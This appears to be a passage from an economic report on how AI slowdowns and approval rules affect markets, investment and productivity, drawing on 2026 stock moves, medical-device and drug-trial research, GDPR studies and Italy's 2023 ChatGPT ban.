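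Software shares probably rose for a different reason. Buyers of ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday may have expected slower AI progress to give established software companies more time before AI agents could replace their products, according to International Business Times Australia's *Global Tech Stocks Tumble as AI Leaders' Slowdown Warnings Spook Investors*. If so, these companies gain from delay without having to build a frontier model.

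### How much of the September fall was due to other news?

Investors had other worries on 14 September. Saudi Arabia had closed an important pipeline after a drone attack, and Brent crude neared $110 a barrel before settling at $105.68. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5% for the first time since 2023, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/14/2026* (2026). Traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise that week at nearly 90%. RTTNews attributed the market's moves that day mostly to the oil price, whereas Xinhua put the calls for a slowdown first.

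The gap of about nine percentage points between chip and software shares is better evidence of a reaction to the prospect of slower AI development than the fall in the indexes is. Oil and interest rates can explain why the whole market fell, but they can't easily explain the gap. Higher rates tend to hurt both groups, because investors value both largely for profits they expect years from now.

News about individual companies still makes the effect of a delay hard to isolate. SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2% in Tokyo. Altman had also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, so SoftBank's shareholders learned of a possible slowdown and a postponed listing at the same time. Nvidia was in talks to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, according to reports cited in International Business Times Australia's *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow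 AI Development*.

The fall in the wider market didn't last. On 21 September the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, closed at a record 27,122, 3.6% above its close a week earlier. Chip shares were among the leaders that day, according to STL.News' *Stock Market Today* (2026). The recovery suggests that investors didn't expect a large, lasting drop in demand for chips. They may still have been worried about a slowdown, though, because oil prices and bond yields had fallen, which could have helped shares recover.

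### Anthropic's rise on 30 November

Amodei's second essay was published before the New York market opened at 9:30 a.m. Axios posted Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) at 9:07, and the Financial Times posted *Anthropic delays next model launch to improve safety* (2026) two minutes later. The event window therefore includes the whole trading day.

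Anthropic had closed at $91.88 on the Friday before. It gained $14.57 on Monday to close at $106.45, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The Nasdaq Composite rose 349.71 points to 24,479.21, as La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 11/30/2026* (2026) records. The market-adjusted return follows from these figures:

- Anthropic's return: 14.57 ÷ 91.88 = 15.86%
- Nasdaq's return: 349.71 ÷ 24,129.50 = 1.45%
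- Difference: 15.86 − 1.45 = 14.41 percentage points

This calculation assumes that Anthropic's shares normally move one for one with the Nasdaq (a β of 1). Estimating β properly requires months of prices, and 30 November was only the company's seventh day of trading. With a β of 3, the abnormal return would be 11.5%, which is still large.

It is harder to say whether a 14.4% move was unusual for Anthropic's shares. They fell 9% on their second day of trading. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) reports a low of $73.85 on 25 November and a close of $121.04 on 3 December. If the standard deviation of the daily price change were 8%, a 14.4% move would be 1.8 standard deviations, and researchers usually look for about two before they rule out chance.

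The timing of the rise also points to other causes, because investors normally respond to a widely reported essay within minutes. Anthropic opened at $96.71, and a third of the day's gain had already come by then. The price was $99.73 at 11:30, according to The Korea Times' *Wall St rises as AI rebound continues, though November losses loom* (2026), so almost half the gain came later.

Buying by index funds may have contributed to the later gain. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that track them had to buy the shares. But MSCI had announced this well in advance, so other investors could have bought early. Shares can also fall when a company joins an index. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it entered the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

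*Anthropic Aktie Prognose* lists two more influences: speculation that November revenue had beaten expectations, and reports of a coming announcement about encryption. AI shares were also recovering generally. South Korea's main index, which is weighted heavily towards memory-chip makers, had risen 6.2% that day, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks See Further Upside As Tech Sector Extends Recovery* (2026). AskTraders' *Nasdaq Gains on Monday but Wall Street Ends November Lower* reported that Alphabet gained 7.35% with no obvious cause. If a company of Alphabet's size could rise that much without announcing a delay, Anthropic's shares could also have risen sharply without one.

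Anthropic had already disclosed in its October listing documents that it had put off pretraining a new model, and it warned that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The filing gave the length of the delay as more than a month. Investors who bought at the listing could therefore have known about the delay before 30 November, when they learned the new start date, the six-week minimum and the 14-day waiting rule.

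Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, makes both of these objections but still concludes that investors did not think the six-week delay would hurt the company. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the delay could have taken 2% or 3% off the share price while other news added much more. The rise is still evidence against a large negative effect, which other news would have been less likely to hide. Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier, so it had a new product to sell during the delay.

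Calls for slower development don't reliably push chip shares down. On 30 November OpenAI also called for limits on AI capabilities, so both leading developers were again arguing for restraint. This time the semiconductor index was up 3% by late morning, and Nvidia closed 1.37% higher. The September essay may already have changed expectations, or the recovery may have hidden the effect.

### When a rival catches up

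In January 2025, news that a rival had caught up mostly hurt the supplier of chips, although such news should hurt the leader and help the follower. On 27 January, Nvidia lost 17%, or nearly $600 billion in market value, as investors took notice of DeepSeek's R1, which came close to OpenAI's best model and apparently needed far less computing power. The Nasdaq Composite fell 3.1%, so Nvidia's market-adjusted return was about −14 percentage points. Meta's shares rose almost 2% the same day.

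DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier, on 20 January, so a study with a one-day window around the release would have missed the fall. Investors apparently reacted once they grasped what the model might mean for spending. Nvidia regained about 9% the next day, which suggests that some of them quickly changed their minds.

Nvidia's shares fell both when developers proposed to slow down and when a follower caught up cheaply. In each case investors seem to have feared that customers would buy fewer chips, so a fall in Nvidia's share price alone can't show that investors fear delay.

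Shares in MiniMax, a Chinese developer, rose by almost 50% in the week of 4 December 2026 after its new model won strong reviews, then lost part of the gain, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. Shares in Anthropic, the leader, also rose that week and reached their highest close so far on the Thursday. Investors evidently saw great value in a follower's progress. A hold on the leading model could give followers a similar opportunity, but no case yet shows how much they would gain.

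### Fear of delay and fear about revenue

The sell-offs of November and December were much larger than the September fall, and delay played at most a small part in them.

| Date | Main AI news | Nasdaq Composite | Chipmakers | Other technology companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | DeepSeek catches up cheaply | −3.1% | Nvidia −17% | Meta up almost 2% |
| 14 September 2026 | Developers call for a slowdown | −0.6% | Chip index −5.9% | Software index +3.3% |
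| 20 November 2026 | Doubts about spending and returns | −5.3% | Nvidia and AMD down at least 10% | Anthropic −9% |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic explains its delay | +1.4% | Nvidia +1.4% | Anthropic +15.9%, Alphabet +7.4% |

Nvidia's shares had been falling since its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in mid-November. Nvidia led a 2.5% drop in the Nasdaq on the 16th, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 11/16/2026* (2026). The heaviest losses came on the 20th, the day after Anthropic's listing. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom*, attributes them to doubts about the cost of data centres and worries that Nvidia would stop helping to finance other AI companies.

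In Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026), Kathleen Brooks of the brokerage XTB listed laws that could harm the US industry among investors' fears, along with financing costs and excessive spending. "Slowdown" in that headline mainly meant a drop in investment, whereas in September it had meant slower development for the sake of safety. A count of headlines about an AI slowdown would therefore mix two different fears.

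The share prices of big cloud companies help to distinguish fear of delay from doubts about AI revenue. If investors expect a safety slowdown to save these companies money, their shares should hold up or rise, as Alphabet's and Microsoft's did in September. They should fall with the chipmakers' shares if investors instead doubt that customers will pay enough for AI to justify what the cloud companies have already spent. Before the market opened on 20 November, Meta and Microsoft were both down more than 1%. Morningstar noted that large technology companies had offered investors shelter in earlier AI scares but did not this time. This fits doubts about revenue better than fear of delay, although general panic would look much the same.

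The cause was clearer on 4 December, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue growth had stalled and that its annualised revenue of $50 billion was about 20% below an internal target. SoftBank fell by as much as 10%, Samsung and SK Hynix lost more than 6%, and Nasdaq 100 futures dropped 2.6%. The Journal attributed much of the shortfall to a slow start for GPT-6.2, which was already on sale, and no one had held back a model.

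These episodes suggest that chipmakers and other suppliers to data centres have the most to lose from a general slowdown. Established software companies may gain, and so may cloud companies that can cut their spending. For a developer whose own model is held back, the likely loss depends on how long the hold lasts and whether rivals keep selling. A long hold would also reduce revenue, so fears about regulation and fears about weak sales could eventually merge. But AI shares may also fall because investors have learned that customers are buying less than expected, so regulation may not account for the whole fall.

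## Do approval requirements reduce investment?

Approval requirements probably do reduce investment, especially by small firms and in products that take years to reach the market. Researchers who studied medical devices, drugs and data protection found fewer new products or fewer investment deals where rules made access to customers slower, costlier or less certain. AI spending didn't visibly fall after the American interventions of June 2026. In July, the four biggest builders of data centres planned to spend more than they had planned in April. But this is weak evidence about a permanent rule, because both holds on releases were short and companies often buy computing power more than a year ahead.

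### What a delay costs a project

A company invests in a project when it expects the revenue, discounted to today's money, to exceed the cost. At a discount rate of 12% a year, revenue that arrives t years late keeps 1 ÷ 1.12^t of its present value. A one-month delay therefore reduces the revenue's present value by 0.9%, and a 90-day delay reduces it by 2.8%.

A delay reduces profit by a larger percentage than revenue, because the developer has spent most of the money before release. Suppose a model's revenue is worth $10 billion today and the model costs $9 billion to build. A one-month delay reduces the value of the revenue by $94 million, which is more than 9% of the expected $1 billion profit.

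These figures assume that the delay applies to every developer, so nobody loses customers to a rival. A hold on one company can cost it much more. If its new model would lead the market for six months and earn the same amount each month, a one-month hold removes a sixth of those earnings. In the example, that is about $1.7 billion, enough that the company makes a loss on the model. In practice the damage would usually be smaller, since a model keeps selling after rivals match it and customers can use the company's older models during the hold. Even so, investors may care more about whether a rule covers every developer than about whether the delay lasts one month or two.

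### Uncertainty and the value of waiting

A delay of unknown length can reduce investment even if it is short on average. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain why in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that can invest now or later holds something like a financial option, which it gives up by investing. If it can't recover the money, it may do better to wait for more information, even when the project looks profitable today.

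Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and has no resale value. Within a year, legislators will choose either a light rule, under which the centre would be worth $15 billion, or a strict one, under which it would be worth $7 billion. The two are equally likely.

- If the company builds now, the centre is worth $11 billion on average, so the expected gain is $1 billion.
- If it waits a year, it builds only under the light rule. It then has a 50% chance of gaining $5 billion, which is worth $2.2 billion today at a 12% discount rate.

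The company should wait. If it knew that the centre would be worth $11 billion, it would build immediately. In this example, uncertainty therefore delays the investment even though the average outcome is the same. A fixed 30-day review doesn't cause this delay, because the company learns nothing useful by waiting.

The argument is weaker when rivals compete for the same customers. If a competitor would take 60% of the gain during the year's wait, waiting would be worth only $0.9 billion and the company should build now. Large technology companies seem to see their position this way. In April 2026, 劉 reported in *拆解科技巨頭最新財報*, an article on a Taiwanese financial news site, that these companies generally considered spending too little on AI more dangerous than spending too much.

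AI companies can also recover part of their investment if a release is blocked, because most of their money goes into chips and data centres that can run many different models. A drug company can't use a failed trial to sell another drug. Waiting to invest is therefore less valuable for a data centre than for a drug trial, although it may still matter for a specialised product that depends on one model.

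### First entrants and deregulated medical devices

Medical devices offer a long record of approval decisions. In the United States, makers of high-risk devices must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new product is safe and effective before they sell it. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) compared the first company to market a new kind of device with the companies that followed. The pioneers spent 7.2 months, or 34%, longer in approval. Stern roughly estimates that a delay of this length accounts for at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

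Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but clear instructions shortened them. Stern also studied nine devices for which the FDA had published formal guidance on what applications should contain and how it would evaluate them. Approval times for later entrants then fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation*. Unclear requirements may therefore have caused much of the pioneers' extra wait.

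Under an approval requirement for AI, the developer of the most capable model would often be the pioneer. Its rivals could learn from its application what officials want, which would reduce the reward for being first. The seven-month wait is less applicable to AI, because many models lose the lead sooner than that. Officials could shorten the wait by publishing their tests in advance, but the tests under the June executive order are classified, which limits the guidance they can give.

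Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA loosened its rules for some medical devices. The agency sorts devices into three classes. Class III devices need clinical trials, and the approval process costs a company $75 million on average. For Class II, the maker generally has to show that its device resembles one already on the market. This process costs $24 million and delays sales by ten months. Class I requires little more than registration. Over several decades, the FDA moved some established kinds of device into a lower class, at times manufacturers could hardly predict. Rogers compared these devices with similar ones whose rules had not changed or changed later.

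After a move from Class III to Class II, patent filings rose by 200% relative to the comparison groups, and the number of new companies entering the market rose tenfold. After a move from Class II to Class I, patent filings rose by 40%. Small firms and firms with little regulatory experience increased their innovation most. Serious injuries and deaths didn't rise significantly, and adverse events fell after moves to Class I. Rogers thinks companies may have taken more care because they lost the protection against lawsuits that FDA approval had given them.

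These large effects probably overstate what an approval requirement would do to frontier AI. Rogers measured patents and market entry, not money invested, and a patent filing costs far less than a training run. A $75 million approval process can keep a small device maker out of the market, but it is less than half a percent of Anthropic's $16.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's proposal would also exempt most small developers. The FDA loosened its rules only for established devices with a safety record, and a model with new capabilities doesn't have one.

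### Drug trials and the value of a year

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) directly estimates how private investment in cancer drugs responds to a longer wait, using differences in the length of trials. Cancer drugs usually have to prolong life to win approval, and trials take longer when patients survive longer, so a drug for early cancer reaches the market later than one for advanced cancer.

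Their data on trials from 1973 to 2011 fit this explanation. Patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body had a five-year survival rate of about 10%, and nearly 12,000 trials enrolled them. Patients with localised cancer had a survival rate of about 70%, and just over 6,000 trials enrolled them. Fewer than 500 trials tested ways to prevent cancer.

To check whether early cancers simply offer fewer scientific opportunities, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and other blood cancers. For these, the FDA often accepts changes in blood cells as evidence that a drug works, so researchers don't have to wait to see how long patients live. Among these cancers, those with longer survival did not have fewer trials. From this comparison, they roughly estimated that each year added to or removed from the time to market changes research investment by 7–23%.

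Patents explain part of the effect. A drug company normally files its patent before the trials begin, so a longer trial leaves fewer years of protected sales. In the model that Budish and colleagues use, the expected value of those years is:

protected years = p × (β^c − β^T) ÷ (1 − β)

Here p is the chance that the drug succeeds, c is the number of years before it goes on sale, and T is the number until the patent expires. The factor β is the share of their full value that sales a year from now are worth today, given impatience and the risk that something better replaces the drug. When β is close to 1, the result is close to p × (T − c), so each year of delay removes about one year of protection.

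The formula also fits an AI model if T is the time at which a rival catches up. A short hold can therefore matter much more in AI. An extra year of trials uses up 5% of a 20-year patent, but a one-month hold uses up a sixth of a six-month lead. If a rule delays the rivals equally, however, T increases along with c and the company keeps its full lead.

Scaling the drug estimate to a 90-day delay would give a 2–6% fall in investment, but this is a poor forecast for AI because drug companies spend most of the money on one product that may sell for decades, whereas an AI developer uses the same computers for each new model. The evidence on what companies choose to develop applies better to AI. Among trials that lasted more than 20 years and had recorded funding, essentially all had public funding, which suggests that private companies avoid projects that take too long. AI companies might likewise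 spend more on smaller models that fall below a rule's threshold, or on internal uses that need no approval.

### Start-ups and apps under European privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how companies use personal data but doesn't require approval before a product goes on sale. Its effect on investors is still relevant because many companies didn't know what would count as compliance.

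Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture-capital deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. Monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, and by 30.3% for companies up to three years old, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the study's publisher. Deals for consumer-facing companies began to fall after the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, two years before it could be enforced, so investors responded to the prospect of regulation as well as to the regulation itself.

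Foreign investors seem to have been more cautious than local ones. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6% relative to deals in the United States. The estimated 13% fall for European investors was not statistically significant. American investors also joined more deals led by Europeans, who may have understood the local rules better.

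In a later version with the same title, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) added a comparison between industries that rely heavily on data and those that don't. This helps separate the law's effect from anything else that affected all European companies in 2018. Financing rounds with American but no European investors still fell by 19.2% in the data-reliant industries.

Part of this fall may be investment that moved elsewhere. If Europe and the United States each had 100 deals and ten moved from Europe to the United States, Europe would have 90 and the United States 110. Europe would then have 18% fewer deals than the United States, although the total hadn't changed. A national approval requirement for AI could have a similar effect if investors can back developers it doesn't cover. Moving abroad helps a developer much less if the requirement applies to every model sold in a large market.

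The GDPR also appears to have reduced the number of new products. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47.2%. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed.

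Many of the missing apps would have failed anyway. But developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the total. The study has no good comparison group, because the GDPR applies to any app that handles Europeans' data, wherever the developer is based. Other changes in the app market may therefore account for some of the fall.

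The results on start-ups and apps apply less to frontier developers than to companies that build products on frontier models. These companies often have little money and no legal department. A requirement that applies only to the largest models would spare them the paperwork, but they would still have to wait for the models they use to be approved.

### AI spending before and after June 2026

Planned capital spending is the most direct evidence on investment in AI, because it includes the data centres that companies intend to build. The table gives plans for 2026 in billions of dollars. The April figures, announced before the government intervened, come from 劉, and the rest come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

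| | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | About 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | At least 140 | 190 | 175 | 170 |
| Total | About 640 | 695–725 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

City AM's *Big Tech results* gives a different April total, about $650 billion, perhaps because it counts only AI infrastructure. By the companies' own figures, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together raised their spending plans by $35–40 billion between April and July. Microsoft's plan fell, although the two sources may measure its spending differently. Microsoft cut another $5 billion in October because suppliers delivered capacity late.

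The four companies' actual spending also rose, to more than $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. September's calls for a slowdown sent chip shares down sharply but didn't lead to large cuts in October.

Still, the plans might have risen faster without the interventions. Some of the increase also reflects higher prices, since Meta gave component costs as a main reason for its April increase. The companies also had little time to react. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12–18 months before it needs it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If its suppliers plan as far ahead, a loss of confidence in June 2026 would mostly affect spending in the second half of 2027.

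David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst quoted in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), predicted a "chilling effect" on research. He thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model because it feared a similar order, and that foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but it had released a new generation of models by September.

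Investors kept financing Anthropic as well. The company's estimated value was $965 billion in May, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, and it listed in November at about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus that orders like the one in June could recur and seriously damage its reputation, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Rapid revenue growth may have outweighed this risk, so the higher valuation doesn't show that investors ignored it.

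### Computing contracts and the cost of a pause

Long contracts are another reason AI spending responds slowly to regulation. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade on computing from six partners, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which drew on a confidential prospectus. About 80% of this is under commitments that Anthropic can't cancel or must pay for even if it doesn't use the capacity. The largest items are $161.2 billion for leases of equipment related to the chipmaker Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon. Anthropic can cancel most of a further $84.5 billion arrangement with Elon Musk's xAI at 90 days' notice.

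MarketWatch later estimated the total at $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating this figure as fixed debt, because it combines firm commitments with spending that may never happen. Anthropic removed its own total from the public version of its filing.

The contracts protect the companies that build data centres. If a government delays the release of one of Anthropic's models for a month, Google and Amazon still receive their payments, so they have little reason to stop construction. They would be at risk only if Anthropic couldn't pay, and a short delay is unlikely to cause that. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Rating agencies nevertheless rate its bonds one notch below investment grade.

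A developer can also put its computers to other uses during a hold. Anthropic runs its computing capacity as one shared resource, and Tom's Hardware reports that customer demand has consistently exceeded supply. When Anthropic can't sell a new model, it can use the capacity to serve customers of older models or to train the next one.

A pause in training could waste much more money. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or about $33 million a day. If all that capacity stood idle for six weeks, the company would waste about $1.4 billion. Its current six-week delay should cost far less, because it postpones only one training run and leaves the computers free for other work.

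An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that such contracts, combined with pressure from shareholders, give Anthropic a powerful incentive not to pause, even if its own safety researchers recommend it. The article calls for a legal power to stop training or deployment regardless of any computing contract. The incentive is real, and Anthropic also told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to compete. But the incentive hasn't prevented the company from postponing its next model, though stopping would cost more if Anthropic signed more such contracts.

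### Borrowing costs after the midterm elections

Companies that borrow heavily to build data centres are more exposed to the prospect of regulation. If lenders expect a rule to reduce demand for computing, they charge higher interest, and some projects stop being profitable before any rule exists.

Some of this may have happened in November 2026. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reported that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections had added to investors' worries about smaller cloud companies that rent out AI computing. Investors were considering whether tougher AI regulation and new obstacles to building would slow data centre construction. The yield on one CoreWeave bond rose to almost 18%, and the cost of insuring the debts of CoreWeave, Oracle, Alphabet and SpaceX against default reached a record.

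Regulation was probably a secondary cause, since investors had been worried about these companies' debts since October, before the election. Investors also feared limits on construction, which would affect data centres directly, whereas an approval requirement for models would affect data centres only through demand. But a company that pays 18% to borrow can afford far fewer projects, so even a modest fear of regulation could reduce investment by companies whose finances are already weak.

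### Could an approval requirement increase investment?

Approval might attract investment by giving customers a reason to trust new products. If buyers can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one, they may pay less for both or wait for others to try them first. A credible test lets careful developers stand out. Lisa Falzone, co-founder of Athena Security, said in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* that even a voluntary federal review could become a "meaningful trust signal" for companies buying AI.

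The device evidence gives this argument limited support. If FDA approval had mainly raised public confidence, looser rules should have discouraged new companies, but Rogers found that many more entered. However, customers already understood those devices, so they learned little from approval. Approval could be worth more for a model with unfamiliar abilities, but how much more is uncertain because demand for the leading models is already high without it.

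Common Dreams makes the broader claim that licensing made the drug, aviation and nuclear industries safer without destroying them. This is a fair answer to predictions of collapse, but an industry can survive and still receive less investment than it would have under lighter rules. Licensing may also favour established companies. Trevor Horwitz of the compliance firm TrustNet told TechTarget that large AI developers can handle a review more easily than small ones, so total investment could hold steady while fewer new developers enter the market.

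A stronger reason to expect more investment is that a clear law could replace unpredictable orders. In the data-centre example, the company waited only because it didn't know which rule would apply, and it would have built at once under a settled rule with the same average cost. A company can plan around a 30-day review with published standards more easily than around a sudden order like the one against Fable 5.

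An approval requirement would provide this certainty only if the authority kept to a deadline and rarely reversed its decisions. If it could extend a review indefinitely or withdraw approval without new evidence, companies would bear the cost of the review and still face much of the old uncertainty.

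## What does the wider economy lose while a model is unavailable?

A hold of a few weeks probably costs the wider economy little, as long as people can keep using the previous generation of models. The most direct evidence comes from Italy, which lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. Estimates for Italian programmers range from no clear change in output to a 6.4% fall. A delay could cost far more if it caused a slump in AI investment, which accounted for about a third of US growth in early 2026. A delay could also do lasting harm in medicine or computer security, where a later discovery sometimes can't undo the damage.

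### How to measure the loss

The economy loses the extra value the unavailable model would have provided over the best model people can still use. If, for example, Fable 5 saved a programmer 60 minutes a day and the older Opus 4.8 saved 50, the programmer would have lost two hours over the 12 weekdays of the June suspension. Counting all the time Fable 5 saved would give 12 hours, six times the actual loss.

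The developer's lost revenue is a poor measure of the economy's loss. If a customer spends $200 on OpenAI's model because Anthropic's is unavailable, Anthropic loses $200 in revenue, but the economy loses only the extra value the customer would have got from Anthropic's model.

Some of the missing output also turns up later. A team that waits three weeks for a better model and then finishes its software three weeks late loses three weeks' use of the software, but it still has the software. A start-up that runs out of money during those weeks may never finish. The full loss is therefore:

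loss = (daily value of the held model − daily value of the best available one) × days − output recovered later + lasting damage

National statistics can entirely miss the loss from postponed work. If a company postpones work from June to September, output for the year barely changes.

### Programmers during Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's ban on ChatGPT is useful to economists because it came without warning, over privacy, and in only one country. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they can compare the change in Italy with the change over the same days in countries that kept ChatGPT. If output falls 5% in Italy and rises 1% in France, the ban's estimated effect is about −6%, provided output in the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same percentage.

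Three studies apply this method to records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported first results while the ban was still in force. Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced it a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which uses a larger sample and reaches a different conclusion. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) tracks programmers for much longer.

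| | Programmers | Comparison countries | Period | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | 8,193 | Austria, France | First five working days after the Easter-season ban began, in two blocks | Software releases down about 50% for two days, then no effect |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and after | No significant change in overall output |
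| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Output down 6.4% |

The 50% drop was from a low base. On a normal day, 2.4% of the programmers who listed an employer or other organisation published a release, which is a finished version of a program that others can download. The ban cut that to about 1.2%. Broader measures of these programmers' activity did not change significantly, and programmers who listed no organisation showed no effect.

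Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that people spent those two days looking for a way around the ban. Italian searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day. Use of hidden entry points to the Tor anonymity network was about 9% higher that week.

In the larger sample, the only significant overall decline was in closing "issues", the bug reports and requests attached to a project. The chance that a programmer closed one on a given day fell by about a third, from a low base of 1.4%. Less experienced programmers did more without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT's code was often wrong and beginners struggled to notice, though the chatbot may also just have distracted them. An early chatbot could slow some of its users down, which is a reason not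 to apply the result directly to the much better models of 2026.

Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite for beginners, whose output fell most because of the ban. They argue that four days is too short a window, because software moves through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. They also used a different measure, counting how much each programmer did in a week, while Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a programmer did anything on a given day. If someone kept working every day but got slightly less done, only the weekly count would show the drop.

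The longer study is the better guide to a hold of about a month. A 6.4% fall over four weeks comes to a little more than one working day of coding activity per programmer. The measure adds up new projects, code changes and proposed changes, all in public projects, so it is of little use for estimating the monetary value of the lost activity.

In the same data, Italian programmers reviewed and discussed each other's work 9.6% more after the ban than before it, and they started 9.9% more projects. Bonabi and colleagues credit renewed access to ChatGPT. But Italians also had ChatGPT before the ban, so some of the increase may be people catching up on work they had put off. During the ban, programmers' use of languages new to them fell by 8.4%, so learning may have suffered for longer.

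### Italian shares and analysts

Investors seem to have reacted more strongly than programmers. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, paired 228 listed Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in Europe and followed their shares from 31 March to 28 April. They treated companies in the information sector and in professional, scientific and technical services as highly exposed, because generative AI could do or speed up many of their employees' tasks.

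Exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse than the comparison with the rest of Europe implied. Over the four weeks, exposed companies elsewhere in Europe beat less exposed ones by 4.7%, while those in Italy trailed less exposed ones by about 4%. The estimated loss stayed between roughly 7% and 9% when Bertomeu and colleagues measured exposure by investors' interest in AI or by how often managers mentioned it. Smaller and younger companies also lost about 7% relative to larger and older ones.

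Four weeks of lost productivity can't explain a 9% fall. A company worth 15 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.6% of its value if it earned nothing for a month. Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable recovery in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and suggest that the ban damaged confidence in these companies' long-run prospects. If so, the fall mostly reflects investors' fear of future restrictions.

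Other news may also have contributed. In a simpler comparison within Italy, exposed shares fell 1.5% behind the rest in the first three days and 5.5% behind by the end of the ban. Most of the gap opened after those three days, so unrelated events had time to affect it. The Italian market as a whole did not move significantly, so the study provides no evidence that investors expected a national loss. Some companies may have gained because the ban held back their smaller rivals.

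The team's evidence on financial analysts is easier to interpret because analysts in Italy and abroad often cover the same company, so any difference between them can't come from news about the company. In the journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), Bertomeu and colleagues report that analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same company. Forecasts also became less accurate. The gap between the buying and selling prices of Italian shares widened, a sign that traders were less sure what the shares were worth.

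### Why a hold in 2026 is a different kind of loss

Italians lost access to the leading product altogether. GPT-4 had been out for two weeks, and for most people no other chatbot was nearly as good. Programmers still had GitHub Copilot, which completed code as they typed. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Google's Bard among the remaining alternatives, but Bertomeu and colleagues note that Bard did not launch in Europe until July.

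When the US government suspended Fable 5, customers could still use Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models, all far more capable than the ChatGPT that Italy had blocked. They lost only Fable 5's improvement over those models, so the loss per task should be much smaller than in Italy, at least for tasks the remaining models could do.

The number of tasks is much larger, though. *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 55% of people and 37% of workers in the United States used generative AI by August 2025. A small loss per task could add up to a larger total than Italy's, so the Italian results don't set an upper limit.

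Economists would find the June suspension harder to study because Anthropic switched Fable 5 off everywhere at once, leaving no unaffected country for comparison. They could compare people who used the model in its first three days with people who didn't, but early users of a new model are unusual in many other ways.

### How much growth comes from building AI

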